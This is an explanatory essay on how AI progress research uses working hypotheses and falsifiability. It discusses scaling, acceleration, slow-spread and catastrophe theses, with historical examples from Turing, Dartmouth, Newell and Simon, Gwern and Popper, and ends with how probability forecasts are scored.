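# Working hypotheses and falsifiability in AI progress research

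## Theses about AI progress and how they are measured

AI progress researchers study how quickly AI systems are becoming more capable, what drives the change, and how it affects work and the economy. Most start from a broad thesis, for example that more computing power will keep producing better models, and collect evidence with it in mind. When a researcher adopts the thesis provisionally, to guide what to look at next, it is a working hypothesis. It is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it.

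The terms "working hypothesis" and "falsifiability" come from the philosophy of science. They matter in practice here because people act on theses about AI long before anyone has settled them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres on a bet that computing power will continue to matter. It would be useful to know what evidence would show that bet to be wrong.

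### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Inputs are the easiest part of AI progress to count. Much of the recent improvement has come from making existing kinds of systems bigger, as Our World in Data recounts in *Scaling up* (2025). Developers increase three inputs together: the training data, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the computation used for training. For most of the field's history, many researchers had expected capable AI to need a long run of scientific breakthroughs instead.

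Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training run on record in January 2025 took about 50 billion petaFLOP (a petaFLOP is a quadrillion operations), which would take a single high-end graphics card about 45,000 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a large public dataset on AI models. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown by a factor of five a year since 2020.

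A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data and training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute has so far cut the error by 10%, the formula forecasts another 10% cut from the next tenfold increase. For a language model, error measures how badly it guesses the next piece of a text, which is not a direct measure of anything users care about. Early language models struggled with three-digit addition, and larger ones handled it easily once they reached a certain size. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests score answers. Whatever the cause, nobody could have predicted the new skill from the smooth fall in error.

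Researchers also test capabilities directly, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that anyone can compare models. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Leading models went from about 75% correct in December 2024 to 85% in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Such scores can overstate a model's ability, because the questions have sometimes leaked into its training data and many benchmarks are narrow or out of date. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well under test conditions and worse in real use.

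A percentage also doesn't show how large a task a model can complete. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

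The measure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the AI works. AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human experts who set the times had no prior familiarity with them. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which is less than an employee who knows the project could do.

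Effects on work and the economy are harder to measure than either inputs or capabilities, and apparently harder to predict. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing what 2026 would look like. Its predictions about the technology "proved eerily accurate", according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), but those about social impacts mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo later conceded. Use is the easiest thing for researchers to count. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, a faster uptake than the personal computer had. By September OpenAI alone was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Some productivity studies also find that programmers with AI assistants finish certain tasks 20–30% faster, but this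 does not establish how much a firm's output increases, let alone a country's.

Outsiders see only part of the evidence on AI progress because companies hold the newest models and the records of their use. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

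### Four recurring theses

Much of the argument about AI progress comes back to four claims.

The scaling thesis is that AI models will keep becoming more capable as developers put more compute and data into them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has offered the rule of thumb that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". *Can bigger-is-better ‘scaling laws’ keep AI improving forever?*, which quotes the remark, doubts that the rule must hold indefinitely. Under that rule, each equal step in capability requires multiplying resources by a constant factor, so progress stays steady only while spending grows exponentially. The rule covers the resources used to run a model as well as to train it. Developers now get large gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers and from refining it after its initial training, and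 Transformer reports that the benchmark gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Whether those gains support the scaling thesis depends on which resources it covers, which its defenders do not always specify.

According to the acceleration thesis, AI will speed up its own development, because better models help researchers build the next ones sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's findings at Anthropic as strong support. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up. Epoch AI also found acceleration, on three measures of capability, but those measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

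The slow-spread thesis holds that AI's effects will move through society about as slowly as those of earlier general-purpose technologies. Its best-known statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" in this sense. The reasoning is that many steps separate a more capable model from a changed society, and that much of the delay comes from how people and organisations work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. A figure like 1.2 billion weekly users is weaker evidence against the thesis than it may appear, because it counts people who opened an AI product in a given week,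 while the thesis concerns how soon workplaces and institutions reorganise around AI.

The last thesis, the catastrophe thesis, is that advanced AI built with present methods will be catastrophic for humanity. Its versions differ in strength. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI building better AI in a repeating cycle, would be "likely to cause everyone to die, but perhaps it goes well" if it began as early as 2027. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a much weaker claim than saying it will, and harder to refute. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to the whole vocabulary of rogue synthetic minds, arguing that it distorts understanding and misdirects public concern.

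A person can accept several of these theses at once. The scaling and slow-spread theses are compatible, since models could improve every month while hospitals took decades to change how they work. The slow-spread and catastrophe theses are harder to reconcile, because a system able to overpower humanity would presumably not have to wait for organisations to adopt it.

### What a failed prediction shows

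None of the four theses implies a particular observation by itself. A researcher has to add assumptions to derive a prediction, so if the prediction fails, either the thesis or one of the assumptions may be wrong.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 a computer would pass for human in 30% of short typed conversations. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) opens with this forecast. The underlying thesis, that a digital computer with the right program can converse as a person does, includes no date. Turing arrived at his date by assuming, among other things, that a memory of about a billion binary digits would be enough and that programmers would find the right program within fifty years. By 2000, no program had reached the 30% mark.

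Write T for the thesis, A for the assumptions and P for the prediction. The reasoning then runs:

- If T and A are both true, then P is true.
- P is false.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

The inference is valid, but it does not show whether T or A is false. In Turing's case, later evidence points to the assumptions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed fluent conversation in many languages among the things that most experts agree AI can do. Turing's memory estimate looks far too low for the method developers actually used. GPT-3, an early large language model, takes up about 700 gigabytes according to Our World in Data, more than 5,000 times what Turing allowed. Anyone who concluded in 2000 that machines would never converse, because Turing's forecast had failed, would have been wrong to reject T.

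If a thesis T implies a prediction P, then a false P proves that T is false, but a true P does not prove that T is true. P could be true by luck or because a rival thesis also implies it. The philosopher Karl Popper built an account of science on this asymmetry.

Many forecasts about AI are never clearly proven wrong. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when machines would match human thinking. The experts contradicted one another, did no better than non-experts as far as the data could show, and most often placed the event 15 to 25 years ahead, so their predictions take a long time to test. Armstrong and Sotala propose extracting from each claim, even a philosophical one, some part that observation could check, so that people who disagree could eventually come to agree. They warn that this part should reflect the most reasonable version of the claim, not the one that is easiest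 to refute.

### Tests that arrive late

A thesis about AI progress can be out of date before a test of it is published, so patience is less reasonable here than it would be in a slower field.

Time horizons were first estimated to double about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase per year. METR needs at least a week or two to measure one model. An academic study may take six months from experiment to publication, and if the trend holds, the newest models will by then have time horizons about three times as long as those of the models it tested. A study may therefore correctly report that the models it tested fail at a task, even though the models its readers use can do it.

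The tests also become outdated. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Adding new tasks can shift the measured trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, and GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, though the model had not changed. Benchmarks have become outdated even faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts in over 100 fields, leading systems went from about 5% to about 25% during 2025, according to Transformer. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

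AI has progressed faster than both cautious and bold forecasters expected. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematical problems that require novel insight. Three months later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). Lifland and colleagues belong to a group known for expecting very fast progress. The most bullish of them had given even odds that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, but in November all of them moved the likely date to 2027.

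## Working hypotheses and conclusions

Evidence about AI progress tends to arrive late, so researchers choose experiments and laboratories set budgets before anyone knows which theses are true. In the meantime, they can use a thesis as a working hypothesis, a concept that philosophers and scientists developed long before AI research began.

### Peirce and Dewey on hypotheses

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word abduction for the step at which an investigator takes up a hypothesis. His schema for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Abduction* reproduces, runs roughly as follows:

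- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be unsurprising.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

The essayist Gwern Branwen reasoned in much this way about OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The model could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. That ability is to be expected if making a model larger is enough to produce new ones. But the schema gives only a reason to suspect that this hypothesis is true. Perhaps the training text happened to contain many similar runs of examples, which would make the ability just as unsurprising.

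In his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce wrote that "abduction commits us to nothing". It only adds a hypothesis to the list of those to test. Since hypotheses are plentiful and testing them takes time and money, he thought economy should determine the order. A hypothesis that takes two or three days to test should come before one that takes a month, even if it seems much less likely. He considered most estimates of likelihood subjective. He would not accept a hypothesis that yields no verifiable predictions, except as a convenient way of thinking, labeled as such. AI developers follow something like his rule of economy when they train a series of small models before paying for a large one.

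John Dewey, a younger philosopher in the same pragmatist tradition, regarded ideas as instruments for dealing with a particular difficulty. He thought an investigator should hold them tentatively until their consequences were known. In a 1929 passage reprinted by Today in Science History, Dewey pointed out that the working conceptions of science were once speculative hypotheses, and that scientists now take them for granted "because they have withstood the tests of experiment".

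Dewey also held that a true idea is one that works, meaning that it solves the problem that prompted it. This might seem to erase the difference between a useful hypothesis and a true one, but Dewey denied that "works" meant private advantage. A company that has raised a lot of money on a hypothesis about AI has not yet shown that the hypothesis works in Dewey's sense.

### Chamberlin's three methods

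The geologist T. C. Chamberlin described in detail how hypotheses can mislead investigators in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). He distinguished three methods. Under the method of the ruling theory, an investigator looks for facts to support an explanation. Under the method of the working hypothesis, the investigator uses the explanation to find lines of inquiry and wants the facts for their own sake. Under the method of multiple working hypotheses, the investigator develops every reasonable explanation and works on them together.

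Chamberlin recommended using multiple working hypotheses because he thought a single one turns into a ruling theory very easily. A premature explanation becomes a tentative theory, then an adopted theory and finally a ruling theory. He attributed this to people growing fond of an explanation they thought of themselves, as parents do of a child. They linger over the facts that fit it and neglect the others. They may sincerely call the theory tentative, but they are "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative". Holding a theory provisionally for years doesn't justify believing it if the investigation was one-sided.

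His main example was the origin of the Great Lake basins in North America. One hypothesis was that they were old river valleys whose outlets had become blocked, another that glaciers had dug them out, and a third that the earth's crust had bent downwards. Chamberlin thought all three causes had contributed, so each hypothesis had good evidence behind it. The remaining problem was to determine how much each cause had contributed, and a geologist who considered only the glacier hypothesis was unlikely to address it.

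AI progress also has several causes, including more compute, more data and better training methods, so a researcher who looks only for the effect of scale will find it. That researcher would tend to overlook the benchmark gains of 2025, which came largely without larger training runs. *Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects Chamberlin's method of multiple working hypotheses to a modern debate in statistics over whether to test a single hypothesis against a default of "no effect" or to compare several candidate models. His advice is closer to comparing several models.

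### What a working hypothesis permits

A sentence about scaling can be a working hypothesis or one of several other things, depending on what the speaker does with it.

| Kind of claim | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working hypothesis | Uses the claim to decide what to investigate, and leaves its truth open | "Let's suppose error keeps falling with size, and train a larger model to see." |
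| Conclusion | Asserts the claim because the evidence has passed a stated standard | "Error fell as the formula predicted across all eight model sizes." |
| Assumption | Takes the claim for granted while studying something else | "If chips keep getting cheaper, this training run will be affordable in two years." |
| Conjecture | Puts the claim forward as possibly or probably true, whether or not any work follows | "Intelligence may need nothing more than scale." |
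| Forecast | States what will happen and by when | "A model will pass this exam by the end of next year." |

A laboratory can justifiably organise experiments, hire people and spend money on the basis of a working hypothesis, but that does not justify anyone citing the hypothesis as evidence or ceasing to test its rivals.

The rule about evidence is easy to break indirectly. Suppose a laboratory builds a data centre because it expects larger models to be better, and a forecaster then cites the data centre as evidence that they will be. The forecaster has learned what the laboratory expects. The laboratory may have seen encouraging results in private, but then those results are the evidence, and the forecaster hasn't seen them. The data centre does support a different claim, that training compute will grow.

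### The Dartmouth conjecture

The first large working hypothesis in AI research appears in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten people study artificial intelligence for two months the following summer, "on the basis of the conjecture" that learning and every other feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

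"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) conjectured that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture served as a working hypothesis because it set an agenda of seven topics, including language, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Some of the proposal's ideas were openly provisional, such as the suggestion that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some controlled randomness, which it described as attractive but "clearly incomplete".

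The joint proposal named no result that would count against the conjecture, and it is hard to think of one. No particular failure could refute it, because it claims only what is possible "in principle", and somebody might always find a better description later. The proposal's one claim that could fail by a set date was its forecast that a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the topics in a single summer. Even if that forecast had failed, the conjecture could still have been true.

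Some of the founders soon spoke as if the matter were settled. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that there were already machines that think, learn and create, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Many early researchers also thought that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect. This auxiliary assumption made progress in chess look like progress towards human intelligence in general.

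Popular histories exaggerate how widespread this confidence was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than 50 years. Minsky denied making the most extravagant forecast that a magazine attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years.

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. By the mid-1970s most researchers had become wary of giving dates. But they had no reason to give up the conjecture itself, since slow progress doesn't contradict a claim about what is possible in principle.

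Today's models can do much of what the proposers listed. Developers specified a learning procedure and training produced the abilities, so nobody had to describe each one precisely first. This vindicates the conjecture if specifying a procedure that learns a skill counts as describing the skill, but the proposers didn't say whether it does.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Twenty years after the Dartmouth proposal, Newell and Simon (1975), two of the field's founders, made a bolder claim and described it as empirical. Their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, combines them into expressions and runs processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. A symbol is a physical pattern, such as a state of computer memory, and an expression can stand for something else. For example,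 a chess program might hold an expression that stands for the current position and a process that changes it to stand for the position after a move.

Their hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be generally intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

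Newell and Simon used the hypothesis productively. To test sufficiency, researchers chose a task that seemed to need intelligence and wrote a program to do it. To test necessity, they recorded people thinking aloud while solving problems, and tried to write programs that went through the same steps. They drew ideas for new programs from these recordings, including the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a program for many kinds of task.

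Newell and Simon said that their hypothesis, that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, "could indeed be false" and that only empirical evidence could count for or against it. They were less clear about what evidence would refute it. A failed program would not refute sufficiency, because a larger or better organised system might succeed. An intelligent system without symbols would refute necessity, but they also observed that rival theories in psychology were vague enough to be given a symbolic interpretation. They compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, which remains valuable although many diseases are not caused by germs. The comparison is a good defence of a working hypothesis, since doctors can use germ theory to decide where to look, but a poor defence of the claim "necessary and sufficient", which allows no exceptions.

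The hypothesis becomes a conclusion within the lecture. Newell and Simon acknowledged that few programs performed at an expert level, and that programs that had to see, hear or move about fell far short of human performance. They also counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence in their favour. By the end, they said the study of logic and computers had revealed that "intelligence resides in physical symbol systems", which they called the most basic law of their science.

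David Chapman, who worked in this tradition, writes in his Meaningness essay *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* that for decades researchers did not test their theories strenuously. When they finally did, he says, nearly everything turned out to be wrong. A typical paper reported that a program had produced the desired output on three small inputs, then argued at length about what this meant for the mind. "We knew we were right, and just wanted to prove it," Chapman writes. The research programme collapsed around 1990. His account is one participant's harsh recollection, but it matches what Chamberlin said would happen.

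It is still hard to say whether the hypothesis was false. On a strict reading, today's language models look like a counterexample to necessity, because their developers didn't build them out of symbols that stand for things, though one could reply that such symbols form during training. On a loose reading, any pattern of 0s and 1s in a computer is a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* cites the computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, who point out that anyone who isn't a dualist or a mystic must then accept sufficiency. The loose version can't be refuted, but it wouldn't have helped a researcher in 1975 decide what to build.

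### The scaling hypothesis

The Dartmouth proposal described the main obstacle to AI as people's inability to write programs that made full use of existing machines. Later researchers worked from the opposite hypothesis, that the main obstacle was a lack of machine capacity.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of the field that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while. Systems that relied on search or learning, with far more computation, later outperformed those earlier systems. Sutton presented this as a lesson already learned, so it was closer to a conclusion than a hypothesis. He named no result that would count against it. Since he granted that built-in knowledge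 always helps in the short term, only a lasting success for the knowledge-based approach could be a counterexample, and he didn't say how long it would have to last.

Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is a more specific claim. It holds that once researchers have a suitable general design for a neural network, they can train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. Gwern contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It holds that researchers must still discover the right algorithms for separate components, roughly like the parts of the brain, and that scale then makes each component more powerful.

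OpenAI acted on the strong version. Gwern called this a "startup-like bet" and thought it was why the organisation, originally a pure nonprofit, set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, and cost roughly $5 million to train. Gwern had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, and admitted being wrong.

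Of the three examples, this one came with the clearest account of how it could fail. Gwern wrote that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that the models might be too small by a factor nobody could afford. The design might also stop improving while its performance was still poor, or larger models might keep absorbing facts without learning anything more abstract. Gwern also extrapolated the fitted curve to predict that a thousandfold increase in compute over GPT-3 would lower the model's prediction error from about 1.73 to 1.24 on the scale used. Anyone with enough computers could check that number, but Gwern said "I don't know" when asked what abilities a model with the lower error would have.

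The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* offered a rival hypothesis. It predicted that bigger models would be useful, but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. Their abstract reasoning would improve but stay weak compared with their other abilities, and little would come of the improvement. The mathematical results of 2026 make that last prediction look wrong. But developers had by then added a good deal of other kinds of training, so scale alone may not have been responsible.

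Opinion on the scaling hypothesis changed quickly. In October 2020, five months after the announcement of GPT-3, Gwern could find no comparable model from any other organisation and complained of widespread disdain for the hypothesis. By 2022, in *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Gwern was mocking people who now found it "boringly obvious" that larger models do better. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described the relationship between scale and performance as often predictable enough to call lawful.

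By then, the evidence had shown that error falls predictably as models grow, at least over the range that developers had tried. Even the best way to divide compute between model size and data was still in dispute, and experiments published in 2022 changed the standard answer. The strong hypothesis, that scale will produce general intelligence without further discoveries, is a much larger claim. People who called scaling obvious did not always say whether they meant this claim or the narrower one.

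### Signs that a hypothesis has become a ruling theory

Chamberlin thought investigators don't notice the change as it happens, so it helps to have signs an outsider can check, and the three cases suggest several.

- People start calling the claim a law or a fact, and no test in the meantime accounts for the promotion.
- Its supporters count the lack of a rival in its favour, when hardly anyone has tried to develop one.
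- They put every failure down to too little of the same ingredient. Newell and Simon thought that modest resources were the main limit on progress, and a believer in scaling can always ask for a larger model.
- The vocabulary assumes the answer. Chapman recalls that researchers built a labelled graph, called it "knowledge" and then took themselves to have explained knowledge.
- Evidence for a narrow version gets credited to a broad one, as when a falling error rate becomes proof that general intelligence is on the way.
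- Nobody who holds the claim can say what would change their mind.

Sceptics can have ruling theories too. Gwern accused AI experts of dismissing each new model as "just" this or that, and asked people certain that general AI was far off, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" The question is fair, and it would be equally fair to ask Sutton or someone certain that AI will end in catastrophe.

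These signs show that people have stopped testing a claim, not that it is false. Chamberlin acknowledged that a ruling theory may happen to be true.

### Does research need conviction?

Some researchers would say that their work doesn't allow for this much tentativeness. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has said that large neural networks needed conviction as well as data and compute, because most people in machine learning didn't believe such networks could be trained. Gwern likewise thought that OpenAI's rivals had the money and hardware but lacked "the courage of their convictions". Decades earlier, the philosopher Imre Lakatos had defended scientists who protect a central thesis through early failures.

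Chamberlin accepted part of this. He warned that someone used to weighing several hypotheses may vacillate, and that steadily following a poorer policy can work better than wavering between good ones. He also thought that quick decisions with some error are often better than exact ones that come too late. But he recommended his method mainly for the investigation before a project, and less for carrying the project out.

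Philosophers usually reply that accepting a claim differs from believing it. Accepting a claim, in this sense, means adopting a policy of acting on it for some purpose, whether or not one thinks it is true. For example, a doctor may treat a patient for the most dangerous of several possible illnesses while thinking that another is more likely.

A laboratory can have good reason to bet on a hypothesis it thinks is probably false. Gwern argued that OpenAI had little to lose by betting on the scaling hypothesis, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. As an invented example, suppose a small laboratory gives itself a 2% chance of success by the established route. It thinks the scaling hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and that it would succeed by scaling if so. If the costs and the prize are the same either way, it should bet on scaling. A larger laboratory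 with a 40% chance by the established route should decline the same bet, even if it agrees completely with the small one about the evidence. The size of a laboratory's bet is therefore a poor guide to how likely the hypothesis is.

The separation is hard to maintain in practice. It is difficult to recruit people to a project, or to work on it for years, while describing it as 90% likely to fail, and Chamberlin would expect researchers to develop affection for the hypothesis anyway. A laboratory can reduce the problem by setting a budget and deciding in advance which results would make it reconsider, so that it neither wavers after every setback nor carries on indefinitely. It can also assign people who didn't propose the hypothesis to test it.

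It is also unclear how much conviction contributes to success. Sutskever's account comes from someone whose bet succeeded. The symbolic AI researchers Chapman describes were just as convinced, but they spent decades on theories that turned out to be false. Finding out whether conviction helps would require counting the failures too, and these are harder to find because people who were confidently wrong give fewer interviews about it.

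Researchers can also test competing hypotheses as a field when each is committed to one, as long as they are not all committed to the same one. In 2020, one capable laboratory backed the strong scaling hypothesis and another backed the weak one. By 2022, according to Gwern, DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scaling too, which left fewer large organisations with a reason to look for evidence against it.

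## What makes a thesis falsifiable

Anyone looking for evidence against a hypothesis first has to know what would count as such evidence. For many theses about AI progress, nobody has specified this, and for some, no such evidence could exist. The standard account of the difference between falsifiable and unfalsifiable theses comes from Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934).

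### Popper's criterion

Popper distinguished the claims of empirical science from all others by whether experience could refute them. "It will rain here tomorrow" is empirical because a dry day would refute it, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" isn't, because it is true whatever the weather.

Karl Popper did not think that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, and was annoyed by critics who thought he did. He pointed out that some of these claims, such as early speculation about atoms, had even helped science. The Dartmouth conjecture helped AI research in much the same way.

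A law of nature, on Popper's account, works like a prohibition. The conservation of energy amounts to "There is no perpetual motion machine", so one working machine would refute it. He wrote of such laws that "the more they prohibit the more they say". The same goes for forecasts. Here are three about the longest time horizon that any public AI model will have at the end of 2028:

- It will be longer than today's.
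- It will be at least ten times today's.
- It will be between ten and twelve times today's.

Each forecast rules out everything the one above it rules out, and more. Each is also less likely to come true, since it can't be true unless the one above it is. A forecaster can therefore be right more often by claiming less, so a count of correct predictions means little without looking at what the predictions were.

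A useful thesis has to be falsifiable, and it also has to rule out something that an informed person thinks might happen. "No AI will move the Moon before 2030" is falsifiable, but it isn't useful because nobody expects one to.

### Falsifiable, testable and falsified

A claim can be falsifiable even if nobody can test it yet. Gwern's 2020 estimate of the error of a model much larger than GPT-3 was precise enough to be wrong, but nobody at the time had the computers to check it. Lack of access can also prevent a test, since outsiders can't check any claim against the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. Sometimes a test is feasible but nobody runs it. Popper remarks in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that logic may settle whether a statement is testable, but not whether anyone makes the effort to test it.

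A claim is falsified once researchers accept an observation that contradicts it. Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion by 1967 was falsifiable, and it turned out to be false. A single claim can't be both unfalsifiable and refuted, though people often use "unfalsifiable" as a stronger word for "wrong". When a critic says a thesis is both, the two criticisms usually apply to different parts of it.

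Popper conceded that even a falsifiable claim can never be conclusively disproved, because its defenders can add an assumption that explains the failure away, quietly change a definition, or refuse to accept the result. Suppose someone claims that AI can't solve a mathematical problem that requires insight, and an AI then solves one. Replying that the problem can't have required insight after all would protect the claim from any result. Popper therefore made his criterion depend partly on how scientists act. His supreme rule was that no other rule of method may protect a statement from falsification.

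He also expected a refuting observation to be repeatable. Physicists don't overturn theories because of effects that appear in one laboratory for a while and then vanish. A striking conversation with an unreleased model is similarly weak evidence until other people can reproduce it. A mathematical proof is much better evidence, because anyone competent can check it regardless of how the AI found it.

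### The logical forms of AI predictions

Whether an observation can prove a claim, refute it, both or neither depends largely on the claim's form.

| Form | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI will ever do X | Nothing, since a later AI might | One AI that does X |
| Some AI will do X someday | One AI that does X | Nothing, since a later AI might |
| Some AI will do X by the end of 2030 | One AI that does X in time | The end of 2030 without one |
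| For any task, enough compute will produce an AI that can do it | Nothing | Nothing |
| There is a 30% chance that some AI will do X by the end of 2030 | No single outcome | No single outcome |

"AI will never do X" is a universal statement, like "All ravens are black". Sceptics who make such a claim risk being refuted by a single case, provided they have said what X is. But they can never prove the claim, because even fifty years of failure would not rule out a later success.

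"AI will someday do X" is an existential statement, so one example would verify it, but failing to find one can't falsify it. Popper called such statements non-empirical when they stand alone, because nobody can search all of space and time to establish that something never exists. Adding a date, such as 2030, limits the search. In practice it also helps to limit the claim to publicly available models, since otherwise a believer can suppose that a company has the required model in secret. The dated claim is different from the original thesis, though, so if 2030 passes without X, the believer's forecast was wrong but they can still believe that AI will someday do X.

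An existential claim can be made testable without a date. Popper's example was hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. The bare claim that it existed didn't help anyone find it, and every search failed until the physicist Niels Bohr used his theory of the atom to predict some of its properties. An equivalent claim about AI would specify conditions, such as "A model trained like GPT-3 but with a hundred times the compute will do X". If somebody trains that model and it can't do X, the claim is false, whatever the year.

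The fourth form in the table combines the other two and is the hardest to test. Success on a thousand tasks doesn't prove it, because there are always more tasks to try. A failure doesn't refute it either, since the system might succeed with more compute. Broad versions of the scaling thesis often have this form, as does the claim that "AI will eventually beat any benchmark people can devise".

Words such as "could" and "possible" can make a dated prediction unfalsifiable. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, includes the shared belief that AI will match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. It then names specific benchmarks and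 the years 2027 or 2028, but claims only that the result "is possible". If those benchmarks were still unbeaten in 2029, that would not contradict the specific claim, though the vaguer one would look wrong.

### What a percentage rules out

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI will run a profitable company unaided by the end of 2030. Neither outcome would show that the forecast was wrong, because events with a 30% chance often happen, and the forecaster already thought this one probably wouldn't.

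A large set of probability forecasts can be tested together. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, about 30 should happen. If the events are independent and the percentages are right, between 21 and 39 will happen about 95% of the time, and 50 or more will happen less than once in 10,000 times. Fifty is still possible, so someone has to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be to count against the forecaster. Popper thought this decision required rules of method because logic alone can't settle it. Small sets of forecasts are much weaker evidence. With ten forecasts at 30%, there is about a 3% chance that none of the events happens, even if every percentage is right.

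The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

This works for rain because weather forecasters get a new result every day. But forecasts about AI tend to depend on one another. A forecaster who is wrong about how soon AI will automate research will probably be wrong about dozens of other dates for the same reason, so a hundred forecasts may amount to only a few independent tests. And the events people most want to know about will happen once, if at all.

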